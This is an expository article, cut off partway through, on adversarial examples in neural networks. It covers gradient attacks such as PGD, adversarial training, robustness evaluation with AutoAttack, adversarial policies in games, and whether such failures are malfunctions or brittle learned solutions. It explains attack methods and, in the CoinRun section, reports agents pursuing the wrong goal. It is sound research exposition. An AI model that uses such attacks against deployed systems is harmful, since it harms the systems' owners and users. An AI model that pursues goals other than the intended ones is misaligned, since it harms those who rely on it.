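# Adversarial examples: do neural networks fail because they malfunction or because their learned solutions are brittle?

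## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker chooses to make a machine-learning model err. The attacker usually starts with an input that the model handles correctly, such as a photograph of a dog, and alters it so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns neural networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple arithmetic. A computer adjusts their numerical settings, called weights, to fit a set of examples. Related failures occur in networks that play games or control simulated robots, where an opponent can cause the error through odd but legal play, without tampering with the network's input.

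### The discovery

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Their starting point was an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to check, namely that a network which recognises an image will also recognise any image almost identical to it. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

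$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the network's labelling rule, $m$ is the number of values that make up the image, and the last condition keeps every value within the valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to approximate the answer. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One figure shows photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, next to barely altered copies, all of which it labelled "ostrich".

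Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect on accuracy. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

Networks can also make these errors with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked an MNIST network that then misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence (the probability the network assigns to its answer) of 97.6%. Their perturbations were large by later standards, up to a quarter of the full brightness range per pixel, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered ones easily.

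Transfer, the success of an attack built against one model on another, independently trained model, is the most important finding for what follows. If each network had its own accidental flaws, an attack on one should fail on another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves, trained a network on each, and gave the second network test images they had altered to fool the first. It erred on 5.9% of them, a modest but real increase over the 2.4% error on images with random noise of similar size. When they scaled the same perturbations up by roughly 60%, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise scaled to match still caused only 2.7%. They concluded that networks have blind spots "whose structure is connected to the data distribution in a non-obvious way", but admitted they did not understand how common such inputs are.

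### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns an input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The network computes a score for each label from these numbers, converts the scores into probabilities, and outputs the label with the highest probability.

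The loss measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label $y$. It is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to one and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards zero.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the loss changes as each number changes. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The same algorithm computes both gradients, which is one reason attacks take so little compute.

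Computing that gradient requires full knowledge of the network, and an attack that assumes such knowledge is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the network's outputs and must either try many inputs or build the attack on a substitute network and rely on it transferring to the target.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on how change is measured, and most papers use one of two measures. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

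The usual L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change a pixel's red value from 120 to anything between 112 and 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The attacker can also shift each of the image's other 3,071 values by up to 8 at the same time. The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of it to move one value by half the full range, or spread it evenly and shift every value by little more than 2/255.

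Researchers pick these figures so that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A network could withstand every perturbation within 8/255 and still misclassify an image that is slightly rotated or has shifted colours.

### Projected gradient descent

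The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and, despite its name, climbs the loss instead of descending it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard attack.

The attacker begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. From there the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. Any value that has left its permitted interval goes back to the nearest permitted value; this is the projection. Then the attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats:

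$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted perturbations and $\Pi$ for the projection.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. If the random start moves the earlier red value of 120 to 117 and the gradient keeps the same sign, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection pulls back to 128. In practice the sign may flip along the way, because all the other values are changing too and the gradient changes with the image, and a single large step cannot adjust to such a flip.

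Different starting points can lead to different results, so a careful evaluation repeats the attack from several random starts. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20 steps from each of three random starts and kept the worst outcome for each image. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD.

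### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses this attack as a part of learning. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the examples as they are. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make it small after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

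The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation $\delta_i$ with the highest loss for each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses over the $n$ training images. In practice, each training step runs a short PGD attack on a batch of images, then updates the weights on the attacked images as in ordinary training. The next step runs a new attack because changing the weights changes which perturbations raise the loss most.

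The update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation changes as the weights change, so it is not obvious that the method should work. Danskin's theorem states that the update is still in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack finds a true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the evidence for the method is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. The method failed for small networks trained against PGD, which ended up giving every image the same label, and for networks trained against the one-step attack at large budgets, which adapted to that attack's perturbations and had no resistance to PGD.

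On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images (its standard accuracy) and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy). Without adversarial training, robust accuracy is usually zero. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a conventionally trained network with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at the same budget.

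### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Researchers report robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after the strongest attack they tried. The true value is the share for which no permitted perturbation works, and the two can differ greatly. With 17 permitted whole-number settings for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, nobody can check every permitted version of even one image. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that image, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed, so the reported figure may be too high but not too low. Mathematical certificates instead guarantee a minimum, which is often far below the true value.

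The size of the error depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. The same MNIST network, from Mądry and colleagues, scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

A worse problem is that the attack can fail even when the network isn't robust. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's scores by a thousand. The labels stay the same, but the probability of the predicted label rounds to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can happen unintentionally. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested a CIFAR-10 defence that had 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. A PGD-type attack with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, but the same attack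 with a different loss lowered it to 41.16%.

That replacement loss has the basic form

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct label and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick no longer works.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a test suite of four attacks with fixed settings, so that the person testing a defence can't weaken the test by tuning them. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a targeted form of the loss above. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients, so masking gradients gives no protection against it. An image counts as robustly classified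 only if all four attacks fail.

They ran the suite on 49 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 31.4% to zero. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is good evidence that adversarial training does make models more robust. The small drop also shows that PGD with the usual settings was not quite the strongest gradient attack available.

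RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up, applies AutoAttack to every entry at fixed budgets. It excludes models on which standard attacks are known to fail: those with zero gradients, random components, or an optimisation that runs for every input. It also lists any lower figure that someone obtains with another attack, and it raises a warning when the black-box attack does noticeably better than the gradient attacks, since that suggests masking. In the case behind this warning, the original paper claimed 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it further to 7.40%.

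AutoAttack is still the usual way to measure robustness; *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one of its four attacks and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, which raised the measured accuracies about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. Researchers have also begun to evaluate the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses a framework called AttackBench, which compares each attack with the best result that any of the tested attacks achieves on the same model. A stronger attack may still exist, so the measured robustness is an upper bound on the model's true robustness.

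### Policies and opponents

A policy is a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision per input, a policy makes a long series of linked decisions. Policies are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. In a board game, the agent may receive no reward until the end, when it gets plus one for a win or minus one for a loss.

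For competitive games, developers often use self-play, in which a policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This produces very strong players, but playing well against its own copies is a narrow test of a policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the safe end point is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) notes that self-play is not guaranteed to reach one in a finite amount of training, and some opponent can exploit any policy that falls short of it.

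To find that opponent, the attacker freezes the policy under attack, called the victim, and trains a new policy with a reward for beating it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) did this in simulated robotics games against victims that seemed strong after self-play training, and the victims' win rates fell. The rules of the game limit such an attacker, rather than an $\varepsilon$, and success is measured by win rate. Like robust accuracy, a win rate covers only the attacks tried, so a victim that has beaten every opponent so far may still lose to the next.

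An attack of this kind has to unfold over many steps. The attacker cannot change the victim's input directly. It can only act, which changes the situation the victim observes next, and the victim's reply changes it again. The attack can succeed even if no single reply is an obvious blunder, as long as the sequence leads to positions that the victim rarely met in training and handles poorly. The harm may appear only at the end of the game. An attacker who can alter the victim's observations directly, much as one alters an image, also has to plan over several steps, since one wrong action may do no harm if the victim recovers at the next step.

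In both settings, a system that performs very well on ordinary measures fails against someone who looks for its weak points. One explanation is that training leaves defects that serve no purpose in the learned rule, or that high-dimensional inputs make such failures hard to avoid under any rule. The other is that the network has learned an efficient rule that relies on regularities in ordinary inputs and fails when an attacker disrupts them.

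## Malfunction and brittle solution: what the distinction means

Someone who calls an adversarial example a malfunction may mean that the computer ran the network wrongly, that this particular network has an accidental flaw, or that the network did not do what its makers wanted. The debate about adversarial examples concerns the second meaning, and the other two often confuse it.

### Three meanings of malfunction

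An execution fault occurs when a machine does not carry out its program correctly, for instance because a memory chip fails during a calculation. Nobody explains adversarial examples this way. The same network will normally give the altered image the same wrong label on a different computer. Gradient attacks depend on correct execution, because the attacker uses the weights to calculate how the network will respond.

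Philosophers of technology have asked whether software can malfunction in any other way. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) argue that malfunction, as philosophers of artefacts normally use the word, is only one type of computing error. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) consider a program that should multiply two numbers but adds them because of a programmer's mistake. In their view, the program does not malfunction, because it adds correctly, and the error lies in the design. A trained network could not malfunction on this view either, because it computes exactly the function its weights define, including on adversarial examples.

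de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this view credits engineers with complete control over what the machine does. Modern software is too complex for that, they argue, and its performance can vary in undesirable ways without any hardware failure or design error. Neural networks fit the reply well, since nobody chooses their weights. Training usually starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data end with two different networks.

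This variation leaves room for an accidental defect. According to Floridi and colleagues, an individual artefact dysfunctions when it is less reliable or less effective than one can justifiably expect of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it fails more often than normal motors of the same type. A ballpoint pen whose design makes it write badly on most paper doesn't dysfunction, since it writes as well as any other pen of that type. Floridi and colleagues deny that copies of a program can differ in this way, because they all inherit one design, and exact copies of a network can't differ either. But networks that share a structure, a training set and a procedure, and differ only in their random start, resemble motors from one production line, and one of them may have a flaw that the others lack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford,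 Khanna and colleagues, 2026) describes some adversarial examples as "bugs or blind spots of a particular instance of model weights". People who attribute adversarial examples to malfunction mean this kind of defect, and sometimes also flaws that all such networks share but that contribute nothing to their accuracy.

Failure of purpose is a much wider notion, covering any departure from what a network's designers or users wanted. Every adversarial example is a failure in this sense, because the attacker chose it to produce an answer that people consider wrong. Both sides accept this, so it does not settle whether the network malfunctioned or learned a brittle solution.

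Philosophical work on function helps explain why a network can fail its purpose without having a defect. Ruth Millikan, whom Floridi and colleagues quote, observes that members of a functional category can always be defective, so a heart that cannot pump is still a heart. Whether something is defective depends on what determines its function. For Karen Neander, whom they also quote, a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what natural selection favoured it for. Egan explains in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander's 2017 book applies this idea to the mind, basing the standards for correct mental representation at least partly on the functions of cognitive systems.

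An image classifier goes through two selection processes, and whether it malfunctions depends on which one defines its function. Training selects weights because they lower the average loss on the training examples. A developer then selects the finished network because she wants to sort photographs of dogs. When the network mislabels an attacked photograph, it fails at the developer's task, but its weights may still be doing what training selected them for. This is only an analogy, since Neander's account concerns biology. Floridi and colleagues offer a simpler comparison, noting that a missile designed for slow aircraft does not malfunction just because it cannot hit a modern jet. Ordinary training contains no attacker, so a network that copes badly with one may not be malfunctioning either.

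### The brittle-solution argument

The rival explanation is that the network has learned a rule that works on ordinary inputs and fails when someone disturbs the regularity behind it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the argument for this famous. Its premises are:

1. Ordinary training rewards average accuracy only.
2. The data contain features that predict the label and that a small perturbation can reverse.
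3. Trained networks use these features.
4. Successful attacks work by reversing them.

Therefore the failure comes from the learned rule. The argument is that the part of the computation that produces the wrong answer also produces right answers on ordinary images. This is a stronger claim than saying that the failure comes from the network's weights, which is true of any failure because every output does.

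The claim about training is a simplification. Training minimises a loss, which is only a stand-in for accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists four influences on which rule a network learns: its structure, the training data, the loss and the optimisation method. Cross-entropy loss, for example, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The argument needs only the weaker claim that ordinary training does not strongly favour features that survive an attack. Evidence that it does would refute the argument. Finding that directly rewarding robustness made no difference would also weaken it, but adversarial training substantially raises robust accuracy.

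The data may contain features that predict the label even though permitted perturbations can reverse them. Whether they do is a separate question from how any network uses such features. Showing that a classifier restricted to reversible features does no better than chance on new, unaltered images would refute the premise that the data contain predictive ones.

Even if the data contain such features, networks might ignore them. To test this, a researcher could scramble the features in ordinary test images and leave everything else intact. If a network's outputs stayed the same, it would not be using those features. Geirhos and colleagues point out that rules based on quite different features can all do well on the same test set, so high accuracy on ordinary images can't show which features a network uses.

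Of the four claims, the one about how attacks work is the most open to counterexamples. A network may rely on reversible features and also have unrelated flaws, and an attacker will exploit whichever raises the loss. Some adversarial examples leave every predictive feature in place, and these are counterexamples. Ilyas and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out other causes of vulnerability. The claim can therefore be true of one attack and false of another on the same network, and its importance depends on the share of successful attacks it applies to.

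### A watermark and a corrupted weight

Three tests help tell the explanations apart for a given attack. The prediction test checks whether the signal the attacker manipulated predicts the labels of unaltered images. The recurrence test checks whether independently trained networks make the same error on the altered image; Crawford and colleagues use four siblings, trained from different random starts, for each network they attack. The removal test checks whether standard accuracy falls when the network is made insensitive to the signal. Two imaginary classifiers show what clear results would look like.

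The first reads a watermark. Suppose that every picture in a collection of dog and cat photographs carries an invisible mark, which raises 1,000 particular pixel values by 2 (on the 0-to-255 scale) in dog pictures and lowers the same values by 2 in cat pictures. Each value varies far more than this from picture to picture, say with a standard deviation of 20, so a single pixel reveals almost nothing. If the variations are independent, however, the average of all 1,000 values has a standard deviation of only

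$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 0.63$$

and the mark shifts that average by 2, which is more than three standard deviations. A classifier that checks only whether the average is above or below its usual level will label about 99.9% of the pictures correctly. An attacker can lower each of the 1,000 values by 4 in a dog picture, half the usual budget of 8, and so turn the dog mark into the cat mark. With the opposite change to cat pictures, the classifier gets about 99.9% of the attacked pictures wrong.

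The mark predicts the labels of unaltered pictures, and other classifiers trained on the same collection would probably learn to use it too. Without the mark, this classifier would do no better than chance. All three tests therefore indicate a brittle solution. No part of the classifier is broken, but it learned to detect the mark instead of dogs.

The other classifier recognises animals by their shape. After training, a storage error changes one of its weights from 0.02 to 200. The computer still runs the network correctly, but with one wrong weight. This weight connects a detector for fine checkerboard patterns to the "ostrich" score. Such patterns hardly ever occur in photographs, so the detector's output is usually close to zero and standard accuracy stays the same. But if an attacker adds a faint checkerboard that raises the detector's output to 0.1, the ostrich score goes up by 20 instead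 of 0.002. This is a malfunction on every test, because checkerboards are no more common in pictures of ostriches than in other pictures, the siblings do not have the bad weight, and restoring the old value does not reduce accuracy.

Recurrence alone is weak evidence that a network has found something useful in the data. If a training program has a bug, all the sibling networks may acquire the same useless sensitivity, and the error will recur even though the signal predicts nothing. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner adds the possibility of processing artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for example, appears reliably in photographs but is not an object in the scene.

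Checking whether a network loses accuracy without a signal can also mislead. A classifier that uses both the watermark and the animal's shape might lose no accuracy without the mark, because the shape is enough, even though it had been relying on the mark. The prediction test deserves the most weight, provided there is also evidence that the network uses the signal. Recurrence is also a matter of degree, since in the MNIST transfer experiment of Szegedy and colleagues the second network erred far more often when the perturbations were larger. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum.

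A brittle solution may still be bad engineering. Floridi and colleagues discuss a gas range that scorched the floor because its makers left out an adequate heat shield. Every unit did this, so no single unit was defective. The type as a whole misfunctioned, however, because other ovens cook equally well without damaging floors. They do not count a petrol car's exhaust as a misfunction as long as no comparable car avoids it. By the same reasoning, if robust networks could match ordinary ones in accuracy and cost, one could fairly call the vulnerability of ordinary networks a design fault, even where it comes from useful features.

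### Overfitting, shortcuts and wrong goals

Overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. An overfitted network does well on its training images but worse on new images from the same source. A brittle solution, like the watermark reader, does well on both and fails only when the regularity it relies on changes. Transfer is further evidence against overfitting as the general explanation. Buckner notes that if networks were merely fitting noise, it would be hard to explain why networks with different training sets often give an adversarial example the same wrong label.

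Shortcut learning is much closer to a brittle solution. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails on systematically different data where the intended rule would still work. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new images with the same arrangement but did no better than random guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned position instead of shape. Either rule fit the training images, so the network could not have determined from them which one its designers intended.

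They also describe a real counterpart of the watermark. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals it had trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Many shortcuts have nothing to do with small perturbations. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that recognise cows by the grass around them and fail when the cow stands on a beach. Replacing a meadow with a beach changes the picture far more than a budget of 8/255 allows, and a network could depend on grass even if no perturbation within that budget could hide it. A network can also be vulnerable to tiny perturbations without having learned a shortcut, as the corrupted weight shows. Geirhos and colleagues claim only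 that shortcut learning explains adversarial examples "at least partly".

In goal misgeneralisation, a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the right end, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went on to the right end.

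Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over its recorded behaviour $\tau$,

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is the probability of that behaviour if it comes from an agent that pursues some reward, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ is its probability if it comes from a policy that nobody has optimised for anything. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

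Two replications agree with the main result. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent reached it in 55.50%. The small difference may only be due to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin in passing, so the raw success rate is weak evidence of its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level if the training coins were spread over its rightmost 20%. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure with even less variety, by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels.

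The CoinRun agent has a brittle solution in the broad sense, since "go right" earned full reward in training and stopped working when the coin moved. But no attacker searched for that change, and anyone can see it. Langosco and colleagues also point out that skill is much easier to separate from goal in a game than in image classification, and they use adversarial examples to illustrate the difficulty. In a game, an observer can follow a long series of actions and recognise skilful play towards the wrong goal. A misled classifier produces only a wrong label, which looks the same whether an attacker reversed a useful feature or a weight was corrupted.

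## Predictive features that small changes can reverse

The perturbation that causes a wrong label may reveal why the network failed, which the label alone does not. If attacks work by reversing features that predict the label, their perturbations must contain information about the classes, and a new network should be able to learn the classes from them. If attacks only exploit flaws that don't help predict the label, the new network should learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues defined these features and then ran this test.

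### Useful and non-robust features

The definitions concern two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the whole data distribution, so that features are comparable. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

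$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\rho$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The average is positive when $f$ tends to be high in class $+1$ and low in class $-1$. A feature with the opposite tendency is just as good, since one can flip its sign.

A useful feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it still predicts the label after the attacker has done the worst to it:

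$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations of $x$, and the infimum is the lowest value that any of them can produce. A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not meet this condition for any $\gamma\ge 0$, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

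A feature is useful if it helps predict the label on average, so it can still mislead on particular images, even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained network on 4.28%. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on that 4.28% to non-robust features that pointed to the wrong label. When they filtered out the finest detail, it got 31.8% of those images right. These results probably overstate the effect of such features, because any two networks disagree on some images, and almost any change to images that a network got wrong will correct some of its answers.

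Ordinary training has no way to tell a robustly useful feature from a useful non-robust one. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_f$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big]=-b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]$$

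This loss depends on a feature only through its usefulness. It doesn't include the infimum, so it treats two equally useful features the same even if a tiny perturbation reverses one and barely affects the other. Ilyas and colleagues chose this loss for simplicity, but cross-entropy also depends only on how the features behave on unaltered images. The difference between the two features matters only when the loss includes the worst perturbation, as it does in adversarial training.

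### An example with two features

Suppose two features vary independently and follow bell curves. Feature A averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Feature B averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.04. B's class averages are much closer together than A's, but B is the better predictor because its averages are five standard deviations apart, while A's are only two apart. When both features are rescaled to unit variance, A has a usefulness of 0.71 and B has a usefulness of 0.93.

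The best linear rule weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which gives $1/1^2=1$ for A and $0.1/0.04^2=62.5$ for B. In class $+1$, the score $A+62.5B$ has an average of

$$1+62.5\times 0.1=7.25$$

and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{7.25}\approx 2.69$. The score has the right sign unless it falls 2.69 standard deviations below its average, so the rule is right 99.6% of the time.

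An attacker who moves each feature by 0.2 towards the other class lowers the score by $0.2+12.5=12.7$, almost all of it because of B. The average score becomes $-5.45$, about two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 2%. A rule that uses A alone is less accurate on unaltered data, at 84%, but the same attack lowers its accuracy only to 79%.

Under this attack the usefulness of A falls from 0.71 to 0.57, so A is a robust feature, while that of B falls from 0.93 to $-0.93$. Any weight on B, positive or negative, makes a linear rule worse against this attacker, so the most robust linear rule ignores B, which limits its accuracy to 84%. Whether real networks must also lose accuracy to become robust is a separate question.

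The definition has a loophole, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge and credit to Gabriel Goh. Suppose a third quantity N averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On ordinary data, $A+10N$ predicts the class about as well as A does, because N hardly varies. But moving N by 0.2 shifts the combination by 2, enough to reverse it. The combination therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although N, the part the attacker exploits, predicts nothing. The corrupted checkerboard weight in the earlier example could qualify in the same way. Meeting the definition is therefore not enough to show that a failure comes from a brittle solution, so the argument depends on the experiments.

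### Training on robust features only

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, ordinary training should produce a robust network once those features no longer predict the label. Nobody knows how to delete them from photographs directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. The network was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Its last layer is a linear classifier, and the inputs to that layer, written $g(x)$, are the features the network uses.

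For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps of gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

They labeled the resulting image $x_r$ as $y$. The robust network responds to $x_r$ much as it does to $x$. Features that the robust network doesn't use should still come from the random starting image, which is unrelated to $y$. This is an assumption, because changing the pixels could alter these features too.

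They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images without any attacks and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

| How the network was trained | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
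| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified images resisted far more attacks than the ordinary network, even though its training included no adversarial examples. In the control, filtering through an ordinary network lowered standard accuracy nearly as much but brought no robustness, which rules out the filtering procedure itself as the reason. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images did not just encode the filter's weights. AutoAttack did not exist yet, but Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different loss, and robust accuracy never dropped by more than 2%.

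The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. To study the gap, Ilyas and colleagues trained another network on filtered images built from random noise instead of photographs. At the 0.25 budget, that network kept 77.33% accuracy on its own training images, 62.49% on filtered versions of the test images, and 48.27% on the original test images. Part of the gap is therefore the usual drop in accuracy on unfamiliar images, and part comes from the difference between filtered and real photographs.

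In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply to comments on their paper. They treat the robustified set as a counterexample to any claim that a component of ordinary training, such as the optimiser or the architecture, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. But the filter scrambles everything that the robust network does not rely on, useful or not, so this experiment cannot show that the scrambled features were predictive.

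### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which perturbations were the main link between images and labels. For each training image, they chose a target class $t$ and ran 100 steps of PGD within an L2 budget of 0.5, lowering the loss for $t$ so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would give the image that label. They stored the altered image with the label $t$, so a picture of a dog that the network now classifies as a frog is labeled "frog", although a person still sees a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on the original test images with their correct labels.

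They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a target drawn from all the classes with equal chance. In the deterministic version, the target is always the next class in the list, so every dog image is labeled "frog".

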